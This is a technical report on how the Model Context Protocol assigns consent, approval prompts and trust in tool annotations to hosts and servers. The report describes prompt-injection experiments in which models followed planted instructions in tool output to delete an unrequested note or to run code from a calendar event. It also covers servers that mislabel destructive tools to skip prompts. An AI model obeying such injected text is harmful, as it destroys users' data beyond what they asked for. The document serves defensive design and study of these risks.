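# How the Model Context Protocol divides consent and safety duties between hosts and servers

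## Hosts, clients, servers and the path of a tool call

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs. For example, a user might ask an assistant to tidy a notebook from a chat application that has no notebook features. A separate program manages the notes and provides tools for the assistant's language model to use, including one that permanently deletes a note. MCP defines the messages in which the notes program describes its tools, the chat application calls them, and the notes program returns the results. If the model interprets "tidy" as "delete", the chat application sends the deletion request in one of these messages. Whether a person can approve the request first depends on what the developers of both programs have built.

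Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published MCP in November 2024, according to *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, an article in the Japanese trade publication @IT. Thirteen months later, Anthropic donated the protocol to a Linux Foundation fund that Anthropic had co-founded with Block and OpenAI, as described in its *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). In *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*, the protocol's lead maintainer, Soria Parra (2025), counted 10,000 active servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build on MCP. He also listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code among the products that support it. The current revision dates from 28 July 2026, and its release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports nearly half a billion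 downloads a month. According to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Launches MCPA Certification to Validate MCP Expertise*, ChatGPT users made 98 times as many tool calls through MCP in August 2026 as in January. These figures are better evidence of growth than of size, because automated builds download the same library repeatedly and the number of tool calls in January is unknown. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a firmer number, 29,242 GitHub repositories in the official registry of MCP servers.

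### The three roles

The host is the application the user works in, such as a coding assistant, a chat application or a program that a developer has built with an agent SDK. It runs the model, keeps the conversation and forwards the model's tool calls. The notebook program is a server, which can be a process on the user's own laptop or a service on the internet. A client is a component inside the host that connects to exactly one server, so a host that uses a notebook, a calendar and a code repository through three servers runs three clients.

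The specification often uses "client" when describing work that only the host can do. The message diagram in Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the specification's page on tools, shows a model, a client and a server, but no host. A rule on that page that clients should prompt the user applies in practice to the whole application.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* includes the design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full history stays with the host. The notebook server therefore receives the name of a tool, some arguments and little else. It cannot determine whether the title "old draft" came from the user's sentence, a guess by the model, or text that a stranger planted.

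The host holds the conversation, so it could judge what the user wanted, but it has only the server's description of the tool and normally cannot see the code behind it. The official overview of the Model Context Protocol describes tools as arbitrary code execution. The host therefore cannot be certain what a tool will do. The server can determine that, but without the conversation it cannot judge whether the user wanted it.

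### From the request to the deleted note

Yao and colleagues built a small test server with a `delete_note` tool and asked several hosts to delete the note titled "old draft". This call is a good one to follow because it is about as simple as a destructive call can be.

Before the model can choose a tool, the client has to find out which tools exist. It sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a definition of each one. A definition of the deletion tool could look like this:

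```json
{
  "name": "delete_note",
  "description": "Permanently delete one note from the notebook.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "title": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Exact title of the note"
      }
    },
    "required": ["title"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
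    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

The name identifies the tool only within this server. Two servers may each offer a `delete_note`, so a host that uses both needs a way to tell them apart, such as a prefix. The model reads the prose description when it chooses which tool to call. The input schema, written in a standard notation called JSON Schema, defines the arguments. This tool takes one piece of text, the title. The annotations are optional statements by the server about how the tool behaves. They are useful mainly to the host, which can consider them when it decides whether to interrupt the user.

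The host then gives the model these definitions together with the user's request. The model cannot run anything itself, so it produces structured output that names `delete_note` and gives "old draft" as the title. The host reads this output before anything in the notebook changes.

This is the first point at which a person can intervene. The host can hold the call, show the user the tool and its arguments, and wait for an answer. If the user declines, the server never receives a request. In the experiment, two coding agents, Crush and Codex CLI, showed an approval dialog in interactive use before any call reached the server, and cancelling the dialog prevented the call. A host without an approval step sends the call without asking the user.

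What the client sends is short. With the metadata left out, it comes to this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_note",
    "arguments": { "title": "old draft" }
  }
}
```

The omitted metadata covers the protocol version, the client software's identity and the optional features it supports. Every request has carried this information since the July 2026 revision, because the protocol no longer has sessions. The official Model Context Protocol schema also provides fields for the user's answers to the server's questions, but no field in which a host could record that a person approved the call. A deletion request therefore reaches the server in the same form whether the user reviewed and accepted it or nobody saw it.

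The server provides the second point at which the user can be asked. Instead of deleting the note, it can return an `input_required` result containing a question. The host displays the question, and the client repeats the original call with the user's answer attached. The protocol calls this elicitation, and it works only with a host that has declared support for it. With any other host, the server has to delete the note or refuse without asking the user, and Yao and colleagues point out that the specification doesn't say which it should do.

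If nothing has stopped the call, the server deletes the note and returns a result marked `complete`, with a line of text confirming the deletion. The host passes the text to the model, which tells the user that the note was deleted. If the deletion fails, the result has `isError` set to true. Hosts should let the model read such errors so that it can correct its arguments and try again, so one request from the user can lead to several calls. If an approval prompt covers only the first call, the model can make the later ones without the user's approval.

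Assistants sometimes ask "Shall I delete this note?" in the chat before they act. The model decides both whether to ask and what to call after the reply, so nothing outside the model holds the deletion back, and the question is not a third point. Yao and colleagues count a confirmation only where the decision comes from outside the model, which excludes a question in the chat.

### Why a model calls a tool the user did not want

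The simplest reason is that the model makes a mistake, by misreading the task or picking the wrong note. The other is prompt injection, in which text the model reads makes it follow someone other than the user. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol explain on the project's blog that language models act on instructions they find in content, and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a web page, email or calendar event.

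Such an attack needs only a notebook. In a second experiment by Yao and colleagues, the user asked for a list of the notes and the deletion of "old draft". The read-only tool that listed the notes returned the titles followed by an instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. Four of the five low-cost models tested carried out that second deletion in at least some runs. The server in this scenario is not malicious, and its deletion tool works as defined. It receives equally well-formed calls to delete the old draft and the tax records.

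### The four hints and their defaults

The annotations in the definition above are MCP's four behavioural hints. The 26 March 2025 revision added them to the specification, and the current schema has the same four with the same defaults. A server may set any, all or none of them.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Meaning when false | Value if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing in its environment | The tool may change something | false |
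| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may be destructive | It only adds things | true |
| `idempotentHint` | A repeated call with the same arguments has no further effect | A repeated call may have a further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | It works in a closed domain, as a memory tool does | true |

For `delete_note`, the first two values are obvious. The third, `idempotentHint`, depends on how the notebook works. A second request to delete "old draft" does nothing if titles are unique, but it might delete another note if two notes can share a title, in which case the author should set the hint to false. The fourth is false because the tool touches only the user's own notebook.

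A tool without annotations takes the value in the last column on every row. `readOnlyHint` defaults to false and `destructiveHint` defaults to true, so the host has to assume that the tool changes something and that the change may be destructive. The maintainers describe these defaults as deliberately cautious. They kept annotations optional so that servers would stay easy to write, and many servers have none. A host that follows the defaults will therefore interrupt the user for an unannotated tool that lists notes, just as it would for one that deletes them.

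The defaults apply to each hint separately, which can surprise authors who set only some hints. For example, if a server offers an `add_note` tool and sets only `readOnlyHint: false`, the tool still counts as destructive. The author has to add `destructiveHint: false` to mark it as non-destructive.

Host developers can make a related mistake by writing code that treats every missing value as false. This is correct for `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint`, but `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` default to true, so the host treats every unannotated tool as one that only adds things in a closed domain. The official C# library of the Model Context Protocol avoids this by giving `destructiveHint` a third state, unspecified, which clients should read as true.

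`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` have no meaning on a read-only tool. `destructiveHint` distinguishes destructive changes from purely additive ones, and a read-only tool makes no changes. If a server sets only `readOnlyHint: true`, `destructiveHint` keeps its default of true, so the tool appears to be both read-only and destructive. The host can resolve this by checking `readOnlyHint` first and consulting `destructiveHint` only when `readOnlyHint` is false. `openWorldHint` has meaning whether or not a tool is read-only. A read-only web search, for example, can return a page that contains an injected instruction.

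The schema defines "destructive" too narrowly for decisions about consent. A tool that sends an email deletes nothing, so its author could in good faith set `destructiveHint: false`, even though nobody can take the email back. Yao and colleagues use a wider definition, under which a tool is destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. A host that relies on `destructiveHint` alone may call some of these tools without asking the user, even if every server annotates its tools honestly.

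## What the specification asks of hosts and of servers

The Model Context Protocol specification gives two different answers to whether a host must ask the user before it forwards a call to `delete_note`. The overview page states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The tools page only recommends, with a SHOULD, that a human who can deny tool calls always be in the loop, and it lets developers choose any interface for interacting with the user.

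The table below lists the duties related to consent and tool safety. It keeps the original capitalization and the original term for whoever bears each duty. "Hosts", "clients" and "applications" all refer in practice to the program the user works in, while "implementors" covers the developers of both sides. The schema is the file that defines the protocol's messages and fields.

| Duty | Who bears it | Binding word | Page |
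|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool | Hosts | must | Overview |
| Obtain explicit user consent before exposing user data to servers | Hosts | must | Overview |
| Consent to and understand all data access and operations | Users | must | Overview |
| Provide clear interfaces for reviewing and authorising activities | Implementors | should | Overview |
| Build robust consent and authorisation flows | Implementors | SHOULD | Overview |
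| Keep a human in the loop who can deny tool calls | Nobody named | SHOULD | Tools |
| Present confirmation prompts for operations | Applications | SHOULD | Tools |
| Make clear which tools the model can use, and when it uses one | Applications | SHOULD | Tools |
| Prompt for confirmation on sensitive operations | Clients | SHOULD | Tools |
| Show a tool's inputs to the user before calling the server | Clients | SHOULD | Tools |
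| Validate results before the model reads them, set timeouts, log tool use | Clients | SHOULD | Tools |
| Consider annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers | Clients | MUST | Tools |
| Never base tool-use decisions on annotations from untrusted servers | Clients | should | Schema |
| Validate all tool inputs | Servers | MUST | Tools |
| Implement proper access controls | Servers | MUST | Tools |
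| Limit the rate of tool calls | Servers | MUST | Tools |
| Sanitise tool outputs | Servers | MUST | Tools |
| Respect security constraints | Servers | must | Architecture |

The table contains five capitalised MUSTs, none of which requires anyone to ask the user anything. Four apply to servers, and one, about whether to trust annotations, applies to clients.

### Whether the lower-case "must" binds a host

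The Model Context Protocol's overview gives words like MUST and SHOULD their technical meanings "when, and only when, they appear in all capitals". These meanings come from BCP 14, a guide to requirement language for internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a strong recommendation, from which a developer may depart for a good reason after weighing the consequences. MAY marks an option. A lower-case "must" has its ordinary English meaning.

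A host that deletes notes without asking therefore doesn't violate any MUST requirement. Its developer has departed from a SHOULD, which BCP 14 allows when there is a good reason, and these rules don't require the developer to record or share that reason.

The overview's sentence still matters, because it is plainly worded and BCP 14 recognises that text can impose a requirement without the capitalised words. But it seems unlikely that the maintainers meant it as an absolute rule. The sentence appears under the heading "Key Principles", and after the principles the maintainers concede that MCP cannot enforce them at the protocol level. They then list what implementors SHOULD do, starting with consent and authorisation flows, so the only capitalised consent duty in the overview is also a SHOULD.

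Other features show the same pattern. In the March 2025 revision, the overview says users "must explicitly approve any LLM sampling requests", in which a server asks the host's model to generate text (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The page on sampling says only that there SHOULD be a human who can deny these requests. The overview also requires explicit consent before a host exposes user data to servers, but the page on roots, which tell a server which folders it may work in, says only that the client SHOULD prompt the user before exposing them. The maintainers seem to write principles in ordinary English in the overview and weaker technical rules on the pages that developers work from.

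The specification uses MUST freely elsewhere. On the current tools page, for example, a client that connects over HTTP MUST reject a tool whose definition contains a malformed header name, such as one with a stray space. For a tool that empties a database, the specification uses only SHOULD.

Because of this difference, an auditor can accurately report that a host without an approval step departs from a recommendation on the tools page and a principle in the overview, but "not compliant with MCP" would be much harder to defend. An organisation that wants a guaranteed approval prompt should write that into its own policy or contract, because a requirement to support MCP does not include one.

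### How much the user has to approve

The pages also differ on which tool calls require asking the user. The overview covers calls to any tool. The tools page recommends confirmation prompts "for operations" in one place and "on sensitive operations" in another, without defining "sensitive". A host that prompts before every deletion of a note but not before listing notes meets the narrowest version but not the broadest.

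Explicit consent also requires more than the ability to deny a call. Suppose a host displays each call for ten seconds with a cancel button, then sends it unless the user cancels. The user can deny the call, so the host arguably follows the tools page. But if the user is away from the screen, the call goes ahead without the explicit consent that the overview describes.

The specification also leaves unclear whether the user approves a tool as a whole or each call to it, so host developers have to decide. One of the overview's principles is that users should understand what each tool does "before authorizing its use", which suggests that they approve the tool. On that reading, a single click when the user connects the notebook server could cover every later deletion, including that of the tax records in the injection experiment. An "always allow" button relies on the same idea. Another principle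 requires users to consent to all operations, which suggests that they approve each call.

The tools page recommends that clients SHOULD show the tool's inputs to the user before calling the server. The stated reason is to prevent data leaks, since a model can be tricked into placing private information in an argument. If a host does ask the user to approve a call, showing the inputs also makes the question much more useful. In a deletion, for example, the user can see whether "old draft" or "tax records 2025" is about to be deleted.

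### What servers have to do

The four MUSTs for servers are ordinary good practice for any program that accepts outside requests. They do not require servers to confirm destructive actions. The injection experiment by Yao and colleagues is a good test of how far these requirements go. In it, the user asked for one deletion, and a planted instruction added another, of "tax records 2025".

Input validation checks that the title is text and, in a well-designed server, that a note with that title exists. "Tax records 2025" passes both checks. Access control checks whether this user may delete this note, and the call passes because the notebook belongs to the user. Rate limiting would stop a model from deleting thousands of notes in a loop, but two deletions are well within any reasonable limit.

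Output sanitising is the only one of the four that might have prevented the deletion, because the planted instruction arrived in the output of the tool that listed the notes. But the tools page does not define what a server should remove. Yao and colleagues wrote the instruction in four formats, including a note from the account owner and a routine housekeeping rule. A notebook can contain genuine text of both kinds, so a server that removed everything resembling an instruction would damage its users' notes.

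A server can therefore fulfil all four duties and still carry out both deletions. Under the tools page, a server MAY also answer a call with a request for further input, which is how elicitation begins, but it doesn't have to. The lower-case duty on the architecture page to respect security constraints adds little, since the page doesn't list the constraints. Even if a server author took it to mean that the user's refusal is final, the duty would have no effect when a user refuses in the host's prompt, because the call never reaches the server.

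### The rule on annotations

The one MUST for clients in the table comes from the tools page. A client MUST consider annotations untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Otherwise, if a host skipped the approval prompt for tools marked `readOnlyHint: true`, a malicious server could avoid the prompt by marking its deletion tool as read-only.

"Consider untrusted" describes an attitude, and developers can disagree about what it rules out. The more specific advice in the Model Context Protocol's schema is that clients should never make decisions about using a tool based on annotations from untrusted servers. This is stronger in substance because it rules out an action, although the lower-case "should" makes it weaker in form. Read literally, it would even stop a host from taking extra care over a tool that an unknown server marks as destructive, which would be odd, since a false warning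 only leads to an unnecessary prompt for the user. When reviewers considered the annotations, they were already debating how much use a client can make of hints it cannot trust.

A host that disregards a server's annotations has to use the cautious defaults, under which every tool may be destructive, so it would make sense for the host to ask the user about every call to that server. But the rule on annotations doesn't require the host to ask, so a host can also satisfy it by ignoring annotations and never prompting. Yao and colleagues traced the code of 41 open-source hosts and found that 32 had no approval step for ordinary MCP calls in a default setup. In all 32, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing. Because these hosts don't rely on annotations, they comply with the only relevant MUST.

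### The case for giving consent to hosts

The host runs the user interface. A server may run in a remote data centre with no display, so its questions normally reach the user only if the host shows them. A few servers provide their own approval web page, but the user has to leave the conversation to answer.

The host also holds the conversation, so it can compare the user's request to delete "old draft" with a tool call that names "tax records 2025". The Model Context Protocol's architecture page makes the host responsible for enforcing consent requirements and handling the user's authorisation decisions.

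Dishonest servers are the hardest problem with making servers, rather than hosts, responsible for confirmation, because a malicious server would skip it. The host asks the user before sending the request, so the user has a chance to refuse even if the server is malicious. This isn't foolproof, because a malicious server can describe a deletion tool as a search and the host may repeat that description to the user.

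There is also a practical argument for putting approval prompts in hosts, because a prompt in one host covers every server that its users connect, not just one. This fits MCP's design principle that servers should be extremely easy to build, with hosts taking on the complicated work. Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 host applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval under default settings. They estimated that this share would fall to 5.4% if every host prompted unless a tool's annotations marked it as read-only or non-destructive. It would fall only to 56.7% if every host instead displayed the questions that servers send, because so few servers send any.

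The 5.4% figure is somewhat too low because it covers only tools that an automated search flagged as possibly destructive. Including the destructive tools that the search missed raises the figure for all 41 hosts to at least 10.6%. The estimate is also based on servers as they are today. It is good evidence that hosts should ask for consent, but much weaker evidence that servers should have no duty to ask.

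Servers have information that hosts lack. Before running a deletion, a database server could count the affected rows and show the user that 40,000 records would be deleted. A host that receives only the text of the query cannot do this. The most useful confirmation question may therefore come from the server, even if the host is the best place for a general rule about confirmation.

When a developer builds an agent with an SDK, the host consists of the library and the developer's own code, and the specification doesn't divide the host's duty between them. All 16 SDKs in the study by Yao and colleagues leave approval off by default. Twelve offer an approval option or a hook where developers can insert their own check before a call. The other four offer neither, so the developer has to build the approval step from scratch.

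The maintainers kept consent with the host when they let servers supply their own interfaces. MCP Apps, an official extension in the July 2026 release, lets a server provide an interactive interface that the host displays in an isolated frame. In its post on the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) explained that an action started in such an interface goes through the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call. A "Delete" button supplied by the notebook server is therefore subject to the host's approval prompt, if the host has one.

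### What the text leaves unassigned

The rule on annotations depends on which servers a client trusts, but the tools page gives no way to decide. A host developer could trust servers from known publishers, servers on a company's approved list, or every server the user has connected. If the developer trusts every connected server, the MUST excludes nothing, because a host calls only connected servers. The maintainers know that people want more guidance on this. One of the five annotation proposals that Model Context Protocol (2026) listed as open in March 2026 was named `trustedHint`.

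A host cannot tell a server that it asks the user before destructive calls, or that the user has approved one, so server developers have to guess. The developers of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, turned its own confirmation off by default because, they said, clients already control destructive calls. If the host never prompts either, destructive calls run without the user being asked. A server that insists on its own confirmation can instead block calls the user has already approved. Yao and colleagues calculated that if every destructive tool without its own approval channel refused to run unless the user answered through elicitation, this would happen in 14.4% of all pairs of hosts and tools.

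**Enforcement.** The protocol cannot enforce consent, as its maintainers concede, because the user answers the host's prompt before any MCP message exists. Someone who tested a host by recording its traffic could detect an unsupported protocol version or a missing field, but not a missing prompt. To detect that, they would have to run the host or read its code. The architecture page makes the host responsible for enforcing consent requirements, which leaves each host to check its own compliance.

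The recommendation for a human in the loop also has no exception for jobs that run without a user, such as overnight jobs, and no instruction for what the host should do then. Codex CLI and Crush, the two coding agents that prompted in interactive use, handle this case in opposite ways. When Yao and colleagues ran Codex CLI without an interactive user, it refused the deletion because nobody could approve it, whereas Crush approves calls automatically in such runs. Model Context Protocol (2026) does address this case in a draft extension for file transfers, which lets the agent's policy decide when no user is present.

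### How the wording changed

The consent sentence dates from the protocol's first version. The overview of November 2024 used the same lower-case wording to require hosts to obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool. It had no rule about annotations because MCP did not have them yet.

The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol added the four hints, which let servers describe their tools, and the first new duty for hosts. Under a clause added to the overview, descriptions of tool behaviour, such as annotations, should be considered untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so hosts have to decide which servers to trust.

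In June 2025 the maintainers added elicitation but did not require servers to use it, and hosts still had to obtain consent. Yao and colleagues cite the June 2025 and July 2026 revisions for the tools page's recommendation to keep a human in the loop, which remained a SHOULD throughout. The November 2025 revision did not change the tool consent requirements either, and its overview repeated the consent sentence and the clause on annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

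The July 2026 revision rebuilt much of the protocol, but none of the nine major and twelve minor changes listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) concerns consent to tool calls or trust in annotations. The revision's draft overview also contains the consent sentence word for word. Together, these are good grounds for treating the sentence as part of the revision in force.

Earlier overviews of the Model Context Protocol had a fourth principle, under which users must approve any sampling request and should control the prompt and what the server sees of the result. The July revision deprecated sampling, and the draft overview omits this principle. Sampling keeps working for at least twelve months after deprecation, and developers whose hosts still support it will need to look for the approval rule on the sampling page, where it was a SHOULD in March 2025.

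## Deciding whether to rely on a server's annotations

*MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) credits Basil Hosmer with the change that added annotations to MCP. During the review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, raised an objection that still applies. He wrote that the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Hosts most need help with unfamiliar servers, whose annotations they have the least reason to trust.

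Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display name in `title`, and especially those that describe what a tool does. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol describe the result as a compromise. Under the specification, every annotation is a hint and clients must distrust hints by default, but each client decides how much weight to give them based on what it knows about the server.

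This answers Spahr-Summers's objection only for servers that the host has some reason to trust. If a company runs its own notebook server behind a login, for example, its developers know what `list_notes` does, so the company's chat application can reasonably skip the approval prompt when the server marks that tool as read-only. The maintainers consider the same hint from a random server on the internet "informational at best".

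The maintainers worry less than Hosmer about `title`, since the worst outcome they see is a bad display name. That seems slightly too relaxed if the title appears in an approval prompt, because a user might approve a deletion under the title "Search notes". Also showing the tool's name and description helps little, since they come from the same server. The host can add something it knows independently, such as the server's address or the package it came from.

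### False warnings and false reassurances

The value of a hint depends on what happens if it is wrong. If an unknown server marks `list_notes` as destructive, the host asks the user about a harmless call, and the user loses a few seconds. If the server instead marks `delete_note` as read-only and the host believes it, the host allows the call without asking the user, and the note is deleted.

The other hints have the same asymmetry. `idempotentHint: true` lets a host repeat a call that seems to have failed. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a payment that goes through although the confirmation never arrives, so the software tries again and pays the invoice twice. Wrongly setting `idempotentHint` to true invites this mistake, whereas wrongly setting it to false only means that someone has to check before repeating the call. Similarly, wrongly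 setting `openWorldHint` to false could lead a host to relax its checks on text from strangers, while wrongly setting it to true leads to unnecessary checks.

MCP treats a tool without annotations as destructive by default, so `destructiveHint: true` gives no new information to a host that follows the defaults. Such a host changes its behaviour only when a server sends a value that calls for less caution, and relying on that value requires trusting the server. The maintainers advise server authors to send these values where they apply: `readOnlyHint: true` on read-only tools, `destructiveHint: false` on additive ones and `openWorldHint: false` on closed-domain ones.

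Warnings are useful in hosts that are less careful than the defaults. A host that normally runs tools without asking can still stop before running one that a server marks as destructive, whether or not it trusts the server. The table shows the safe action in each case.

| | Hint that raises caution, such as `destructiveHint: true` | Hint that lowers caution, such as `readOnlyHint: true` |
|---|---|---|
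| **Trusted server** | Ask the user, and show a warning | The host may skip the prompt, if its policy allows this for read-only tools |
| **Untrusted server** | Ask the user, but don't treat a missing warning as a sign of safety | Ignore the hint and ask, as for a tool without annotations |

The lower-left cell does not follow the schema's advice on untrusted annotations literally, because a false warning does little harm. But if a server marks everything as destructive, its users could get used to clicking "approve" without reading.

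The upper-right cell also needs care, even when the hint is accurate. A read-only web search can still send private information to an outside company in its search terms. In the injection experiment by Yao and colleagues, the tool that returned the planted instruction was also read-only. A host can skip the prompt for such a tool, but it should not treat the tool's output as safe just because the tool is read-only.

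### What hosts use as evidence of trust

The specification has no test for a trusted server, so host developers have to choose their own evidence. That evidence needs to support the claim that the server's hints are accurate enough for the host to skip a prompt. A user can have good reasons to install a server without knowing whether its hints are that accurate.

The Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote in March 2026 that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust and make no further distinctions. Installation shows that someone wanted the server's features, or at least agreed to connect it, but not that they looked at the annotations, which hosts rarely display. Someone who installs a notebook server for its search function has probably never considered whether its `tidy_notes` tool deletes duplicates.

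The publisher's identity is better evidence because the host can use it to establish who is responsible for the server. A host can check the web domain of a remote server, or the account that published a local package. Neither check shows that the publisher labelled the tools correctly, or that an attacker has not taken over the account. The host has to get the identity from somewhere other than the server's own messages. The name a server gives itself may not be unique, and the Model Context Protocol tools page advises clients not to rely on it to tell servers apart. If a host stores "trusted: notebook" in its settings, it could end up trusting any server that calls itself "notebook".

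A decision to trust one publisher can cover many servers. Trofimov and Novikov found that one publisher, `io.github.pipeworx-io`, accounted for 1,274 of the 4,838 remote servers that returned tools in their survey. All 44,227 of its tools had all four hints set, most of them apparently from one template. A host that trusts this publisher gets all four hints for every tool, but if the template is wrong for some tools, the host accepts the same error on every server that uses it.

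A curated directory adds a judgement by someone other than the publisher. The value of that judgement depends on what the curator checks, so a host developer should find this out before treating a listing as evidence. Confirming that a server starts and has a working description does not test its annotations. To test them, the curator would need to read the code or run each tool and compare its effects with the annotations.

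The official registry provides much weaker evidence than a curated directory. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 locally run servers at random from the registry and tried to start each one once, without credentials or repairs. Only 195 completed the opening exchange of messages. Another 53 needed credentials, two packages were unavailable, and the remaining 150 never started properly. Some of those 150 might have worked on a second attempt, but a listing does not show that anyone has tested the server recently. In addition, each server's publisher supplies the registry's information about it.

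Afsar ran the same test on 24 hand-picked servers, a mix of official examples and popular community projects, and 16 of them started. Their tools were also more likely to have annotations. Choosing servers this way helps find ones that work and have annotations, but Afsar did not test whether the annotations were true.

An organisation's own allowlist can be the strongest evidence of the four if someone reviews the tools before adding a server. The reviewer can compare each hint with the code or documentation, correct the wrong ones and supply the missing ones. The host then relies on the organisation's classification instead of the server's. But many allowlists record only that a security or legal team permitted the connection. To justify skipping prompts, the list should also record who reviewed which tools, and in which version.

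Any evidence a host uses covers the server and its author, but not the material that passes through the server. Researchers demonstrated this in an attack that the Model Context Protocol maintainers cite. They put malicious text in a Google Calendar event description, and an MCP calendar server returned it to a model that also had a tool for running code on the user's machine. The model followed the text and ran code. The attack did not require the calendar server to give any false information about itself or its tools.

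### When a server changes its tools

A user or reviewer accepts a server as it is on a particular day, but the Model Context Protocol tools page allows the set of tools to change over time. A notebook server that offered only `list_notes` on Monday may offer `delete_note` on Tuesday. The server can also change an existing tool's description, arguments or hints.

The protocol gives clients two ways to learn about changes to a server's tools. A server that has declared support for change notifications SHOULD send one when its tool list changes, but only to clients that have opened a stream to receive them. The notification contains no details, so the client has to fetch the list again to see what changed. The list also comes with a time limit in milliseconds, `ttlMs`, during which the client MAY consider it fresh. The example on the tools page sets this limit to 300,000, or five minutes. The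 Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the time limit describes it as a supplement to notifications, and a client can use both.

Change notifications and time limits don't protect the user from a malicious server, which can omit the notification and set a long limit. Even with an honest server, a host may act for some time on a hint that the server has withdrawn. A May 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol lets clients fetch the tool list early if they suspect a change, and use an old list if fetching a new one fails. This keeps tools available during a network fault, but a host that uses an old hint to skip a prompt should probably resume prompting the user until it can get the current list.

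The tools page doesn't require a host to compare the new definitions with the old ones, tell the user about a difference or ask for consent again. If a user has clicked "always allow" for `tidy_notes` and the server then adds a `permanent` argument, the host can keep calling the tool without asking the user and not break any rule on that page.

A host can detect changes to tool definitions itself by storing a copy or fingerprint of each definition when the user accepts it. The fingerprint should cover the name, description, input schema and annotations, because the model reads the description, and the schema determines what the model can ask the tool to do. Each time the host fetches the tool list, it checks each tool against the stored copy or fingerprint for that name. If a definition has changed, the host suspends any standing approval for that tool and asks the user before the next call.

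A host can immediately apply an annotation change that calls for more caution, such as a switch from `readOnlyHint: true` to `false`. It should apply a change that calls for less caution only after the user or an administrator has accepted the new definition. Otherwise a server could get onto an allowlist with cautious hints and later change them to remove the prompts.

Repeated questions about changed definitions might annoy users, but changes may be fairly rare. Afsar reports that Bharti followed 19,099 servers in the registry for 88.6 days and found that the descriptions of only 8.6% changed. The most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all changes. These descriptions covered whole servers, though, and the definitions of individual tools may change more often.

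Comparing definitions cannot detect a change in the code behind them. The first version of `tidy_notes` might only list duplicate notes and be correctly marked as read-only. If a later version deletes the duplicates and the developer forgets to update the hint, the host receives the same definition as before. For a local package, an organisation can prevent this by fixing the version and reviewing each upgrade. The operator of a remote server can replace the code at any time, and the user has no upgrade to review or refuse.

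Afsar found that the share of servers in the registry available only remotely grew from 42.6% on 14 July 2026 to 49.7% on 22 August, overtaking the share available only as packages. Two counts don't establish a trend, but fixing the version is impossible for the roughly half of listed servers that are available only remotely.

The July 2026 revision makes remote servers easier to audit. A server must not vary its tools from one connection to another, although it may vary them according to the user's permissions. An auditor with the same permissions as a user should therefore see the same list. A malicious server could break this rule, but an auditor who found two different lists for the same permissions would have clear evidence of the violation.

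### Honest servers with wrong or missing hints

Evidence about the publisher helps a host avoid servers that lie. It helps much less with honest mistakes, because a reputable developer can also copy a template without checking the values or forget that a tool has side effects. In both cases, the host receives the same false `readOnlyHint: true` and skips the confirmation prompt.

Yao and colleagues assumed that servers were honest, and their results indicate roughly how often hints would wrongly remove a prompt. Even if hosts prompted for every tool not annotated as safe, 5.4% of host and tool pairs would still lack approval, because servers declare some destructive tools read-only or non-destructive. Those tools make up roughly one in twenty of the destructive tools that their automated search flagged. Some of these annotations, such as `destructiveHint: false` on an email tool, may be wrong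 only under the wider definition of "destructive".

People and models can also disagree about a tool when they can read its code. Yao and colleagues had two language models from different companies classify the sampled tools, and the models agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89% of cases. Two human annotators then checked a sample. They agreed with the models on 51 of the 56 tools they felt sure about, and judged the actions of the other five reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. A server author has to make the same judgement without a second opinion, so some hints will inevitably differ from what hosts expect.

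A host might catch mistakes by comparing hints with other information. If a tool called `delete_note` has `readOnlyHint: true`, for example, the host can ask the user despite the hint. This is worth doing because it takes little effort, but it will miss many mistakes. Yao and colleagues used an automated search for destructive verbs in names, warnings in descriptions, destructive annotations and confirmation code. In a check of 40 repositories, it flagged only 54 of the 188 destructive tools whose definitions it searched.

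Missing hints are far more common than demonstrably wrong ones. Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official registry on 27 July 2026 and requested the tool list from all 9,234 servers with a remote address, without calling any tools. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. Afsar examined the 2,766 tools on the randomly drawn local servers that started.

| Sample | Tools | Tools with no annotations |
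|---|---|---|
| All remote servers that returned tools | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Random draw of local servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Hand-picked local servers | 200 | 41.5% |

The first figure overstates how widespread annotation is among publishers, because the largest publisher supplies 45.0% of the tools. The second and third better indicate what a host will meet when a user connects an unfamiliar server. They cover different kinds of server, so the difference between them doesn't necessarily mean that remote publishers are more careful. Afsar's sample also leaves out servers that need credentials to start, which may include many commercial services.

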